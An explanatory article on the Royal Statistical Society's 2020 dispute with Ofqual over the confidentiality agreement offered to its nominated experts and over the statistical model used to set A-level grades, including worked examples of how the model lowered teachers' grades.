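# The Royal Statistical Society's 2020 dispute with Ofqual over expert scrutiny of the exam grading model

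## How exam grades were to be set in 2020

In 2020 the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), the UK's learned society and professional body for statisticians, fell into dispute with Ofqual, England's regulator of qualifications and exams, over a statistical model. The government had cancelled that summer's school exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Ofqual was designing the model to help set students' grades. In April the RSS offered expert help. Ofqual asked the society's nominees to accept a non-disclosure agreement, which would forbid them to reveal information received in confidence. The RSS objected to the terms, and its nominees did not take part. The dispute intensified in August, when the model lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Within four days, Ofqual abandoned the model as the sole basis for grades.

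Students in England usually take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18. Universities make most of their offers in A-level grades, which run from A* to E, with U for ungraded. Since reforms that began in 2015, final exams have carried most of the marks in both qualifications, so cancelling the summer 2020 exams left little formal evidence of what each student could do.

### The three bodies and their powers

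Ofqual, the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation, regulates the four exam boards that write and mark GCSEs and A levels: AQA, OCR, Pearson and WJEC Eduqas. It sets conditions that the boards must meet and can enforce them, but it has no authority over schools. It is a government department without a minister at its head, and it answers directly to Parliament.

A 2009 Act gives Ofqual its objectives. The two relevant to 2020 are to keep the standard behind a grade consistent from year to year and to promote public confidence in qualifications. In its 2025 statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ofqual acknowledged that these can conflict, because holding the standard steady sometimes produces results that the public dislikes. It saw its role in such cases as explaining the results and the reasons for them. The Act also lets the education secretary publish a direction naming a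 government policy, which Ofqual must then take into account, though it remains independent of ministers.

The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) has no comparable authority. It is a charity and professional body, founded in 1834, with more than 10,000 members. Its royal charter allows it to certify that a statistician is competent to practise. It can advise a regulator, publish criticism of it and ask other bodies to intervene.

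The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) is the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority. It judges official statistics against a code of practice and publishes its findings. Its influence rests on these public judgements because it cannot order a department to change a model. The OSR took no part in designing the 2020 grades and reviewed the episode only afterwards.

### From cancellation to a plan

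The Department for Education admitted in its evidence to the same inquiry, *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025), that neither it nor Ofqual had a plan for losing an entire exam series. On 16 March 2020 officials still recommended planning for exams as scheduled. They were considering a fallback of asking teachers for grades and then moderating them, but warned ministers that moderation would probably lower the teachers' grades and provoke considerable challenge.

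The government announced on 18 March that the exams would not take place. The next day, officials sent Downing Street a paper with Ofqual's proposed approach. Teachers would estimate a grade for every student in every subject and rank the students. Exam boards would then adjust the estimates statistically towards the grades expected from the students' earlier results and the school's past results. The prime minister agreed that night. The outline of the later model was therefore in place before the society made its offer in April, but nearly all the technical choices were still open.

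The formal instruction followed on 31 March, when Williamson, the education secretary, wrote to Ofqual's chief regulator (*Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, 2020). He asked for calculated results based on the judgement of each exam centre (the school or college that enters students), supplemented by other evidence and standardised across centres using a single approach. Ofqual was to ensure, as far as possible, that standards were maintained and that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". He also wanted an appeal process to check whether the exam boards had used the right data and applied the method correctly, without reopening teachers' judgements of individual students.

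Ofqual could not follow the sentence about the distribution of grades and simply issue teachers' estimates, which tend to be too high. Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April, taking note of the direction, and opened a public consultation the same day. According to Oldroyd, 89% of respondents supported the aims of statistical standardisation, but only 45% of the teachers' unions and representative groups did. Ofqual published its decisions on 22 May. One was that the model should give more weight to a centre's past performance than to its teachers' 2020 grades wherever that made an accurate result more likely.

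By early June, centres had sent in more than five million grades and rank positions. A centre assessment grade was the grade teachers judged a student would most likely have achieved if exams had gone ahead. The rank order listed all of a centre's students in a subject from strongest to weakest.

### How the standardisation model worked

The fullest account of the method is Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report published on A-level results day. Ofqual set up an External Advisory Group in March, and in April and May it tested several candidate models with technical experts from across the sector. It chose one that it named the Direct Centre Performance model.

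Ofqual wanted a model to make grading fair between students at different centres. Teachers had had no common training in how to set these grades, and some centres were bound to be more generous than others. The grades they submitted were high. If those grades had stood, the share of A-level entries at grade B or above would have risen from 51.1% in 2019 to about 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. Ofqual trusted the rank orders more than the grades, because research suggests that people compare students more accurately than they estimate a grade.

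The calculation began with the centre's past results in the subject, which for A levels were those from the previous three years. The exam boards used these to work out what share of the centre's students had reached each grade or better.

Next came a correction for prior attainment, meaning students' earlier exam results. For A levels this was the average GCSE score, and for GCSEs it was the result of national tests at the end of primary school. The boards sorted students nationally into ten bands of prior attainment and looked up how each band had done in the subject in the past. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of students in the top band had achieved an A or better, against 6.7% in the fifth band. With such a table the boards could predict results for any group of students, on the assumption that the group followed the national pattern. They made one prediction for the centre's past students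 and another for its current ones, and shifted the centre's historical results by the difference:

P = c + r × (q − p)

For each grade, *c* is the share of the centre's past students who reached that grade or better. *p* is the share predicted for those students, and *q* is the share predicted for this year's students. The factor *r* is the proportion of students whose prior attainment is known, in the past group or the current one, whichever is lower, and it shrinks the correction where records are missing. *P* is the share of this year's students who are to receive the grade or better.

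Ofqual gave the example of a centre with 35 current students. In the past, 42.7% of the centre's students had achieved at least a B, compared with the 38.3% predicted from the national pattern. The prediction for the current students was 43.7%, because their GCSE results were stronger. The difference of 5.4 percentage points between the two predictions was multiplied by a match rate of 0.89, which added 4.8 points and brought the centre to 47.5%. Because the adjustment used only the change between the predictions, the centre still benefited from having outperformed the national pattern in the past. GCSE results thus affected how many high grades a centre had to give out, but not which students received them.

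The exam boards used the rank order to decide which students received each grade. They gave the top grades to the students at the top of the list and worked down, following the predicted share for each grade. In the example, 47.5% of the 35 students is 16.6, which rounds to 17, so the first 17 students received a B or better.

In the last step, the exam boards gave every student a notional mark based on their position within their grade, then set national cut-off marks so that the results in each subject came close to a national prediction. Students just above or below a boundary were the first to change grade.

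Small classes needed different treatment because a few past results are a poor guide to how the next few students will do. Ofqual measured size by the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the smaller number) of the 2020 entry and the total entry over the past years in the data. Below 5, the teachers' grades stood. Between 5 and 15, the boards blended the teachers' distribution of grades with the model's, and the weight on the teachers' distribution fell steadily from 100% at 5 to zero at 15. Above 15, the model alone determined the distribution. A centre with no past results in a subject was given a size of zero, so its students received their teachers' grades.

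These thresholds applied to the harmonic mean, not the class size. If a centre entered the same number of students in 2020 as in each of three past years, its harmonic mean was one and a half times its class size. At such a centre, the teachers' grades stood in full only for classes of three or fewer and had no weight for classes of ten or more. A class of six had a harmonic mean of 9, which gave the teachers' distribution 60% of the weight.

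Ofqual chose thresholds of 5 and 15 as a compromise. It simulated lower and higher pairs on 2019 data, assuming that teachers would put 30% of students one grade too high. The national share of A-level grades at A or above exceeded the prediction by 0.43 percentage points with thresholds of 1 and 10, 0.89 with 5 and 15, and 1.51 with 10 and 20. Ofqual decided not to offset the excess by lowering everyone else's grades, because that would have penalised students in larger classes for generous grading in smaller ones. On the 2019 figures, about one in five A-level entries, and fewer than one in ten at GCSE, came from a centre small enough, or new enough to the subject, for its teachers' grades to count towards the results.

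### An invented class of 20

Suppose a centre enters 20 students for an A level, as it did in each of the three previous years. The harmonic mean is 30, so the model alone sets the grade distribution. Assume also that prior attainment is unchanged, so the correction is zero, and that the national adjustment changes no grades in the class. The centre's past results imply 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds, while its teachers have proposed 6 As, 8 Bs and 6 Cs.

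| Position in rank order | Teachers' grade | Model's grade | Students lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A | A | 0 |
| 3–6 | A | B | 4 |
| 7–8 | B | B | 0 |
| 9–14 | B | C | 6 |
| 15–16 | C | C | 0 |
| 17–20 | C | D | 4 |

Fourteen of the 20 students drop one grade. The bottom four receive Ds, although their teachers did not think anyone in the class would get a D.

The teachers' grades have no effect on the outcome here. Had the teachers proposed 20 As, or exactly the grades that past results implied, the same rank order would have produced the same results. Ofqual's main argument for the design was that a generous centre could gain no advantage over a strict, honest one. But ignoring the teachers' grades could also harm individual students. The third-ranked student may well have been on course for an A, but past results allowed the class only two. The calculation could not take into account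 that this student was better than the third-ranked students of earlier years unless the class's GCSE results as a whole had improved.

### Results day and the withdrawal

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The calculated grade was lower than the teachers' grade for 39.1% of the 718,276 entries in England, the same for 58.7% and higher for 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of entries fell by two or more. The invented class, in which 70% of students had their grades lowered, therefore represents a centre whose teachers were much more generous than average.

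Judged against the direction, the model had largely worked. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019, whereas the teachers' grades would have raised it by about 12. Ofqual could also cite a trial on 2019 data, in which the model placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. The trial excluded centres with fewer than ten entries in the subject and assumed that the rank orders were correct. In 2020 the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at independent schools but by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) attributed such differences mainly to how many small classes each type of centre had.

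On 17 August Ofqual announced that every student would receive the higher of the calculated grade and the centre assessment grade proposed by their teachers. For 97.8% of A-level entries this was the teachers' grade, and the share of entries graded A or above rose 12.9 percentage points from 2019. The decision also covered GCSEs, whose results were not due until 20 August, so no GCSE student received a calculated grade lower than the one their teachers had proposed.

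Students and opposition politicians had attacked the calculated grades as unfair, and Williamson had come under heavy pressure to drop them. Sally Collier resigned as chief regulator on 25 August.

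## The offer of help and the confidentiality agreement

Four days before Collier resigned, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, wrote to the RSS to dispute its account of its April offer of help. The society had told the OSR that Ofqual wanted the society's experts to sign an agreement that would have stopped them from commenting on the choice of model for years, and that Ofqual never officially answered its questions about the terms. Taylor rejected both statements. Ofqual published the agreement with his letter, and the text settles part of the dispute.

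### Ofqual's existing advisers

Ofqual already had a panel of advisers when the RSS made its offer. In its 2025 statement to the Covid-19 Inquiry, Ofqual said the External Advisory Group was created on 21 March 2020, three days after the government cancelled the exams. The group could have up to twelve members, with up to five from Ofqual's Standards Advisory Group, a standing committee, and up to seven other independent members from the statistical and assessment communities. Mike Cresswell, a member of Ofqual's board, chaired it. Officials from the Department for Education could attend as observers if Ofqual's deputy chief regulator agreed.

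Those from the standing committee included a former head of an exam board, senior education academics from Oxford, and the head of research at Cambridge Assessment, an exams organisation. The others came from schools, the university admissions service UCAS, the inspectorate Ofsted, the Treasury, Oxford and University College London.

The group's job was to consider technical matters in awarding grades, in light of Ofqual's legal objectives and the government's policy. Its terms of reference are undated, but they cite the education secretary's direction of 31 March, so Ofqual must have completed them after the group was formed. The members therefore had his request about the grade distribution from the start, or nearly so. Ofqual's board was confident that it had enough expertise for a robust process, since it could also call on the exam boards. Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's executive director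 for strategy, risk and research, said in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) that around 20 exam board specialists worked on the models.

In written evidence to the same committee on 8 June, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) called the group members it knew "serious and knowledgeable about the issues". Its complaint was about the group's independence. In a letter to the OSR on 14 August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) said the group had too few external members who were neither government employees nor current or former employees of the exam regulators.

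Meadows told the House of Commons Education Committee in September that only one of the ten members worked for an organisation associated with the exam boards. But she was counting only current jobs at exam boards, while the society's test for independence ruled out anyone from the Treasury or Ofsted. The society had also chosen its own nominees because they had no ties to exam boards. The chairman, Cresswell, did not meet that standard, as FE Week describes him as a former chief executive of AQA. The university members had the strongest claim to independence, although some already advised Ofqual through its standing committee.

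Meadows also pointed out that one member of the group belonged to the RSS's own education policy group. The government made the same point in the House of Lords on 23 September. When Lord Watson of Invergowrie asked why Ofqual had not taken up the society's proposal, the education minister Baroness Berridge replied that "a member of the RSS was present on the expert advisory group" (Hansard, 2020). His presence shows that Ofqual had not kept the society's statisticians away altogether, but it does not explain what happened to the offer. The society said that Ofqual had not approached it when launching the consultation with details of the group. If this member had accepted the terms that Ofqual later sent to the society, he could not have told his colleagues there what he heard.

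### The letters and emails, April to July

Sharon Witherspoon, the society's vice-president for education and statistical literacy, wrote to Ofqual on 9 April. She outlined some statistical problems that any method would face and recommended an expert advisory group rather than "a purely internal process" (Civil Service World, *A-Level algorithm row*). She proposed two Fellows of the society, Guy Nason and Paula Williamson. Nason was a professor of statistics at Imperial College London and already sat on a Department for Education advisory group on higher-education figures. Williamson was a professor of medical statistics at the University of Liverpool.

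Ofqual had just set up the kind of group Witherspoon was asking for. An Ofqual spokesperson told Civil Service World that the group first met in early April. The society has given two versions of when it found out. In June it said it had learned of the group from Ofqual's consultation, which opened on 15 April. In its August letter it said Ofqual announced the group and its membership only after the main consultation. If the June version is right, Ofqual disclosed the group within a week of Witherspoon's letter.

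Ofqual then told the society that it could consider the two Fellows if they accepted a non-disclosure agreement. The form is dated 31 March, nine days before Witherspoon wrote, and has blanks for the other party's name and address, so Ofqual evidently had not drafted it with the RSS in mind. Taylor's letter implies that the advisory group's members had accepted the same restrictions, and the spokesperson called such agreements "routine" where Ofqual handled sensitive information.

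The society replied by email on 13 May. It accepted that advisers should not give a running commentary, or reveal confidential information about schools or the models under test, but it objected to the terms. It asked whether Ofqual would keep minutes of the discussions, and whether the public could obtain them under freedom of information law, so that dissenting views went on record. It also asked whether the two Fellows would belong to the advisory group. It repeated its offer to help if the two sides could reach a more suitable agreement.

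Ofqual took 51 days to answer. The society delayed its evidence to the Education Committee in the hope of a reply, then submitted it on 8 June. An early draft mentioned the confidentiality agreement, but the society cut the passage to be constructive and concentrate on larger issues. In the submitted version, the society told the committee that it had offered experts and was still ready to help, but not that the agreement was the obstacle.

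Taylor described Ofqual's email of 3 July as a reply to the society's concerns that gave "assurances about the purpose of this contract". But the Royal Statistical Society (2020), in a letter to him on 24 August, said that the email did not discuss the terms of the agreement, the minutes or the society's other specific concerns about transparency. It contained a general promise that Ofqual would be "fully transparent". It also suggested that Ofqual had never intended the Fellows to join the advisory group, and had wanted the agreement only so that its staff could talk to them freely one to one.

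Both descriptions can be true, because explaining why Ofqual wanted confidentiality does not answer a question about minutes. But by the society's own account, the email dealt with one of its questions, whether the Fellows would be members of the group. The society was wrong to tell the OSR that it "did not get an official response to those questions", without mentioning that any reply had come. Its chief executive, Stian Westlake, was more accurate when he spoke of "a partial response to our questions after 51 days", in remarks that Tes reported.

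The delay probably did more damage than the wording. By the time Ofqual replied, it had already tested its candidate models and published its main decisions. An expert who signed in early July, six weeks before the A-level results, could still have checked the model for errors but would have had little influence on the choice of model. In his letter, Taylor gave no reason for the delay.

### What the agreement prohibited

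Clause 1.1 of Ofqual's seven-clause *Non Disclosure Agreement* (2020) defines confidential information as "all business, strategic, financial, technical, editorial, marketing or operational information" relating to Ofqual that Ofqual supplied for the work on the 2020 grades. The definition covers both spoken and written information, even if it was not sensitive or marked as confidential.

Clause 1.2 makes five exceptions. A signatory could freely discuss information that:

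- became public through no act of the signatory;
- came from someone else who was under no duty of confidence to Ofqual;
- the signatory knew independently of Ofqual;
- the signatory developed without using what Ofqual had supplied;
- a court or the law required the signatory to disclose.

Everything else fell under clause 2.1. The signatory had to keep it "in strict confidence", could not disclose it without Ofqual's written consent, and could use it only for the work for Ofqual. Clause 2.2 allowed disclosure to a government or regulatory body "as required by law", if the signatory told Ofqual promptly and in advance. That exception would not obviously cover a voluntary conversation with the OSR. Other clauses required the signatory to return or destroy papers on request, and to obtain a similar agreement from any third party Ofqual allowed to receive the material.

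Clause 4.1 barred the signatory from announcing or disclosing any involvement in the project without Ofqual's written consent. Clause 6 kept all these undertakings in force for five years from the date of the agreement. On the published form, that means until the end of March 2025, more than four and a half years after A-level results day.

The form was written for an organisation to sign, and it treats the organisation's officers, employees and advisers as part of the signing party. If the society had signed, and not just the two Fellows, the restrictions could have applied to people who never met Ofqual. The agreement did not limit what Ofqual could publish, change its duties under freedom of information law, or mention minutes. The society could not have answered the questions of 13 May by reading the agreement more closely, because the answers depended on what Ofqual decided to do.

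Suppose that Nason had signed, and that on 14 August 2020, the day after the results, he wanted to make three public statements.

He might first have said that the model relied too heavily on schools' past results. Ofqual had published the method the day before, so it was no longer confidential and he could have criticised it as harshly as he liked. But if his criticism rested on an unpublished test that Ofqual had shown him, he would arguably have broken the ban on using confidential information for his own purposes, even if he never described the test. Ofqual would have had trouble proving this, but a careful adviser would have had to consider the risk.

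His second statement might have described who turned the education secretary's request for a familiar grade distribution into a numerical limit on grade inflation, and who argued against it. If he knew this only from Ofqual, and Ofqual had not published it, the agreement forbade him to reveal it until 2025. The agreement has no public interest exception.

The third is "I advised Ofqual." Clause 4.1 required written consent to say this, and the exceptions in clause 1.2 would not have helped, because they only narrow the meaning of confidential information. The ban mattered little for members of the advisory group once Ofqual had announced their names. But Ofqual might not have announced the name of someone it consulted privately, as the July email envisaged for the two Fellows. In that case, Nason could have criticised the published model as a professor of statistics, but he would have needed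 permission to add that he had advised on it.

### The exchange in August

In its letter of 14 August, the society asked the OSR for a review. It wrote that, as it read the terms, the Fellows could not have commented "in any way on the final choice of the model" until years after results day. The press reported the story. Ofqual (2020) responded on 21 August with the letter from Taylor, who also chaired the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's advisory body on artificial intelligence.

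Taylor argued that the agreement "does not preclude anyone from commenting on the model" and prohibited only disclosing confidential information shared within the group. He called this a "normal and entirely ethical mechanism" that let people speak freely and examine confidential data without fear that the information would become public while they were still deliberating. He said members could comment generally on the process and discuss anything Ofqual had published without restriction. He added that the society had cast doubt on the reputations of everyone who had taken part, and asked it to correct the impression it had given.

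Taylor was right about the published model. The society's phrase "in any way" went too far, even for what Fellows could have said about the choice of model. Ofqual's technical report, issued on results day, gave reasons for many of its choices, including the thresholds for small classes, and a signatory could have disputed every one of them.

The society narrowed its claim in its reply of 24 August. It accepted that signatories could have commented on whatever Ofqual published about the model. It said its objection concerned "the choice of the model", including how the work was commissioned and how Ofqual had settled the trade-offs. Westlake made the same case on BBC radio. The Fellows could not have known when signing what Ofqual would later publish, so Ofqual would have controlled how much of the reasoning they could discuss. A lawyer he had shown the agreement to called it "very widely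 drafted", according to Civil Service World's *A-Level row*.

The agreement's text supports this narrower claim. It also shows that Taylor had understated the restrictions. He omitted the ban on use and the ban on disclosing one's involvement, the second of which is hard to reconcile with his assurance that members could comment on the process. Taylor's phrase "confidential information" covered almost anything unpublished that Ofqual had supplied for the project, whereas most readers would take it to mean something like the results of individual schools.

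The society also overreached in its reply. It wrote that a signatory would have breached the agreement by commenting on how the constraint on grade inflation was set, whether it suited the statistical task, and who set it. But the education secretary's direction was public, so anyone could have quoted its request about the distribution of grades and called it a mistake. The agreement would have kept secret only unpublished discussion of how Ofqual and the department turned that request into precise limits.

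Ofqual's defence is weakest on the five-year term. Taylor justified secrecy during the deliberations, which the society had never opposed. Westlake said it was "perfectly happy" to agree that participants would not leak from meetings while they were going on. Ofqual could have argued more strongly for a long term on the grounds that data about individual schools need protection well after results day, as the society accepted, and that advisers may hold back if a colleague can later publish who argued for what. But an agreement could have protected schools' data and the names of speakers for years while letting everyone discuss the statistical reasoning once the results were out. Neither side's August letter mentions such a draft.

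### What became public afterwards

At least one member of the group, Jo-Anne Baird, did comment. Baird, an Oxford professor of educational assessment who also sat on the Standards Advisory Group, wrote *"No, Minister." Why Ofqual's independence is no joking matter* for the education newspaper Schools Week in September 2020. She listed things Ofqual could have done better, such as communicating more before results day and having a more open appeals system. She also defended Ofqual, saying it had known of the problems and had told the government about them. She later co-wrote academic research on the episode that explained how the model worked.

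Her article supports Taylor's assurance that advisers could discuss the process in public. It is less useful for testing the society's complaint, because it does not describe the group's private discussions and relies on what Ofqual's leaders had just told MPs. The article identifies her as a member of the standing committee, not of the External Advisory Group.

Taylor's letter had also raised the possibility of giving outside researchers access to the grading data through a secure service at the Office for National Statistics, and Ofqual pursued this. Ofqual's *Data Sharing Advisory Committee Terms of Reference* (2021), dated 25 January, describes a project to let researchers evaluate the 2020 grading and to "build relationships with the statistical community". The data would let a statistician test how another model would have performed, but not find out why Ofqual had preferred the one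 it used. Westlake had complained in August that the minutes of the relevant discussions were still not public. On 2 September Taylor promised MPs that, after talking to the department, Ofqual would publish its minutes and papers on its dealings with ministers, but the promise did not cover its correspondence with the RSS.

Only part of that correspondence has been published. The society published Witherspoon's April letter and its own two August letters, and Ofqual published Taylor's letter and the agreement. The society offered to release the rest if Ofqual felt that any question of fact remained. Ofqual told Tes that it had nothing to add to Taylor's letter. The emails of 13 May and 3 July are not among the documents listed on the society's *Covid-19* page, and their contents are known mainly from extracts and summaries in the August letters.

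## What the society said was wrong with the model and its secrecy

Ofqual published its full method on 13 August, but the society had been questioning parts of it for months. In written evidence to MPs on 8 June, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) raised doubts about ranking students and relying on centres' past results. A week before the A-level results, the society and its education policy group also discussed the optimism of teachers' grades in the *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (Royal Statistical Society, 2020). The society repeated all three criticisms in its letter of 14 August to the OSR. Each time, it also complained that Ofqual had disclosed too little.

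The society noted on 6 August that exam results depend partly on the questions, the marker and how a student performs on the day, and said estimated grades should not have to meet a higher standard than exam results.

### Generous teachers

Nobody disputed that teachers' grades would be too high overall. Ofqual told its advisers in April that, in past research, teachers had predicted the right grade about half the time, too high a grade a third of the time and too low a grade a sixth of the time. Early calculations in July showed how far some centres' proposed grades exceeded their past results. According to Ofqual, one private college had proposed an A* for 73.8% of its A-level chemistry students, although only 34.2% had achieved one over the previous three years.

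The society objected to how Ofqual corrected for optimism in teachers' grades. It argued that Ofqual could have offset this optimism by collecting more evidence about individual students, whereas the model adjusted grades across whole centres.

Ofqual announced its decisions on 22 May in *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020*. It conceded that it could not tell optimistic or deliberately inflated grades from accurate grades for a class that would have done unusually well, but it still held that giving teachers' grades more weight would reward centres that had graded generously.

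### The middle of the rank order

The exam boards treated each rank order as exact, but the society warned that teachers would be less certain about students in the middle than about those at the top or bottom. According to the Royal Statistical Society, Guy Nason, one of the two Fellows it had nominated, made the same point in his own evidence, which the committee published on 22 July.

If the abilities of 20 students follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the top two is nearly half a standard deviation (a measure of spread), but the gap between the eighth and ninth is only about an eighth of one. In the invented class of 20, teachers proposed a B for both the eighth and ninth students. The model gave the eighth a B and the ninth a C, and the two would have swapped grades if the teachers had ranked them the other way round. Reversing the fourth and fifth would not have changed their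 grades, because both got a B.

Ofqual based its trust in rankings on a literature review, which found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' rank orders and exam results, where 1 means perfect agreement. Studies from before 1997 had found weaker correlations, from 0.45 to 0.79.

Even with a correlation of 0.8, teachers would often put students of adjacent rank in the wrong order. On the same bell-curve assumption, a teacher would put two randomly chosen students in the order of their exam results about four times in five. For the eighth and ninth students, the figure is about 55%, hardly better than chance. An exam would also separate these two partly by luck, but it could give them both a B. Ofqual's trial on 2019 data assumed the rank orders were correct, so it could not test for these mistakes.

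On 5 April Tim Leunig, an economic adviser to the chancellor who also advised Ofqual, proposed that teachers should submit only rankings and that Ofqual should allow ties. He was worried about optimism and bias, but ties would also have helped a little by letting teachers record that they could not separate two students. If the teachers had tied the students ranked 7 to 10, the boundary after the eighth would have fallen inside the tie, and the exam board would have had to choose between giving the class 6 or 10 grades at B or above, instead of 8.

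### Good years and bad years

The Royal Statistical Society told MPs in June that past results were uncertain, both because some schools had taken steps to improve and because results naturally vary from year to year, especially where few students took a subject. Even a centre that teaches equally well every year has good and bad years. In August the society added that the spread of a centre's grades can change even when the average stays the same.

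Suppose that each student in a class of 20 independently has a 10% chance of an A. The expected number of As is two, and the model awards two. But equally able classes would get exactly two As in fewer than three years out of ten, none in about 12% of years, and four or more in about 13%.

The past results are also subject to chance. Among centres with the same 10% rate, about one in seven would have had three or fewer As from 60 students over the previous three years, and the model would then allow this year's class at most one A. Another one in seven would have had nine or more, enough for at least three As this year.

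These figures depend on every student having the same chance of an A. If two students were almost certain of an A and the other 18 had almost no chance, the number of As would barely change from year to year. Anything that affects the whole class, such as an unusually good teacher, would make the number vary more.

Ofqual allowed for chance in small classes by giving weight to the teachers' grades. In June Mike Cresswell, who chaired the advisory group, wrote a technical note to justify the lower threshold. He showed that with five or fewer students, no difference between the teachers' grades and the model's could reach the usual 95% level of statistical confidence. The society did not credit Ofqual for this allowance when it wrote on 14 August that it was not clear whether Ofqual had taken its concerns into account.

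Ofqual said in May that the vast majority of larger centres had shown only small fluctuations. It also decided not to project a school's recent improvement or decline into 2020, because very few centres had shown a steady trend over three years. That was a sound reason not to extrapolate, but the decision did not help students at schools that really had improved.

A class of 20 therefore got no allowance for chance. Ofqual's staff knew this would hold centres' results steadier than in a typical year, and told the advisory group so on 1 June. Later that month they reported that the model's predictions varied less from one year to the next than real results had between 2018 and 2019, and presented this as greater stability. Students in an unusually strong class would get lower grades as a result.

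### Using each student's record

The society wanted Ofqual to use more information about each student and to account for uncertainty. In June it suggested collecting predictions with a measure of how certain they were, using students' GCSE results to gauge the uncertainty, or estimating it from a sample of centres. In August it said that Ofqual could have required earlier exam results, coursework marks and mock exam results for every student, and then considered adjusting grades individually.

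If the ninth-ranked student had much better GCSE and mock results than the eighth, the exam board could have given both a B. If it gave the same benefit of the doubt to the first student below every boundary, the third, ninth and seventeenth would each move up a grade, and the class would have three As instead of two. Across the country, this would inflate grades. The society acknowledged this in its letter to the OSR, saying that giving more weight to individuals might have meant "a somewhat larger uplift".

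Ofqual's advisers had discussed the choice at their first meeting, in early April. Staff had ruled out a single correction for the whole population because some schools consistently add more value than others. The group generally supported correcting each centre's distribution of grades while keeping its rank order. A correction for each student could have changed the order in which teachers had ranked them, and staff thought it risked reading too much into the statistics.

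Ofqual also did not want schools to set extra work for the purpose, because some students had no internet access or resources at home. When it later considered using test results in appeals, its staff noted that schools had held mocks at different times and that only about half had results from the standard aptitude tests. The rank order had an advantage over students' records, because a student who had improved greatly since GCSE could be ranked above classmates with better past results.

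Ofqual staff also told the advisers that predicting grades from personal demographic features would be highly divisive. This argument did not address the society's proposal, which called for academic records instead.

Neither side showed how well individual adjustment would have worked. The society did not propose a particular model, as it acknowledged in May in *RSS alerts Ofqual to stats issues relating to 2020 exam grading*. Ofqual compared eleven approaches and found versions of the Direct Centre Performance model the most accurate. But it had decided to build its models from data the exam boards routinely held, so the comparison could not show what mock results would have added.

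The society argued in June that telling students how uncertain their grades were would help them decide whether to sit the autumn exams. Later that month, Cresswell asked colleagues whether Ofqual should be explicit that the grades were "effectively accurate to +/- one grade", but students still received a single grade.

Two days after Ofqual abandoned the model, the Education Policy Institute (2020), a research organisation, asked whether a confidence interval or a band of results might have eased the controversy. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, made a similar point to MPs in September, saying "If you can't replicate normal grades, don't pretend you can" (Wonkhe, *Ofqual at Education Committee*). But universities would still have had to decide whether a student with a band of B to C had met an offer of a B.

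### What the society wanted published

The society argued for openness because the model depended on judgements that statistics alone could not settle, such as how much grade inflation to allow and what was fair to a student in an improving school. It told the OSR that people should be able to judge whether a procedure is fair before they know whose grades it will lower, because everyone has a stake in the answer once results are out.

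In its June evidence, the society said Ofqual might have given a general description of its planned analyses early on, and it expected more detail later. It had already agreed that advisers should keep quiet during the work. In its August letter, it also accepted that Ofqual could not have produced a detailed algorithm before centres submitted their grades.

In its August letter, the society said Ofqual should at least have published the proposed method and the options considered, the evidence behind the method (including evidence on uncertainty), and a justification of the trade-offs before results day. The society said Ofqual had released only a general description in words, with no statistical details.

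Ofqual had explained some of its main choices. In April it described two broad approaches and said why it preferred the one that relied more on past results. In May it said that such a model worked at the level of the centre and could not reflect individual students doing better than the statistics predicted. On 21 July it published an outline of the method and presented it to about 150 people from across the sector. On 6 August, Ofqual (2020) wrote to Robert Halfon, the Education Committee's chair, forecasting that results would rise by about 2% at A level and 1% at GCSE. The society was therefore wrong to suggest that same day that Ofqual had hardly explained why it had anchored grades to centres' past results. The society had a better case about the alternatives and the evidence on uncertainty.

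### Why Ofqual waited

Ofqual's board decided on 13 May to consult the exam boards, but not the public, on the final details of the model. The public learned of this in October, when Ofqual released the minutes and the education magazine Tes reported them in *How Ofqual decided to keep quiet on grading algorithm* (2020). At the same meeting, the board moved transparency and simplicity to the end of its list of aims for the model. Some respondents to the April consultation had asked for this change because they cared more about fair results than a simple method.

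The society wanted outside experts to review the method, and suggested the Office for National Statistics or the OSR if Ofqual would not involve more independent statisticians. It had not asked for a public consultation on the details, and told MPs in June that there was no time for one. In August it went further and said that Ofqual should have set out alternative models for wider discussion.

Time was short, but Ofqual could have published its comparison of eleven approaches ten weeks before results day. It had made that comparison by 1 June using past results, without needing 2020 data, and its board chose the type of model on 3 June, while centres were still submitting grades. The 2020 data mattered for the details. In late June, after seeing the grades teachers had submitted, Ofqual's staff reversed a recommendation to give those grades more weight at some grade boundaries.

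In an email on 3 July, Ofqual's staff gave two reasons for holding back the exact rules. Schools might use them to work out their students' results early, perhaps wrongly, and a few centres that had not finalised their grades might exploit them. The first concern was serious, because the school in the invented class example knows its rank order and past results, so it could use the formula to calculate most of the grades itself.

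But neither reason explains why Ofqual could not publish what the society called the minimum. A table of how accurately each of the eleven approaches reproduced past results would not have revealed any student's grade. The risk of cheating ended once the last centres had submitted. On 25 June, Taylor told colleagues that they needed to settle the argument about adjusting teachers' grades before results day, and suggested an announcement as soon as they had enough evidence.

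### The Education Committee's report

MPs on the Education Committee backed the society on openness and cited its evidence in *Getting the grades they've earned*, published on 11 July 2020. They credited Ofqual with a swift response to an immense challenge, according to About Manchester, a local news site. But they called for a "transparency guarantee", a commitment to publish details of the model immediately, and told Ofqual not to fear scrutiny or open debate, Tes reported. Tes asked Ofqual twice whether the details would come out before results day, and Ofqual would say only that it would publish them in the coming weeks.

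The committee was more concerned than the society about bias against particular groups, including students from poor families or ethnic minorities and those with special educational needs. The society had raised possible bias against ethnic minority students in June, but said there was no obvious statistical way to deal with it. Ofqual had also refused to correct rank orders for bias, because it could not tell which ones were affected or by how much.

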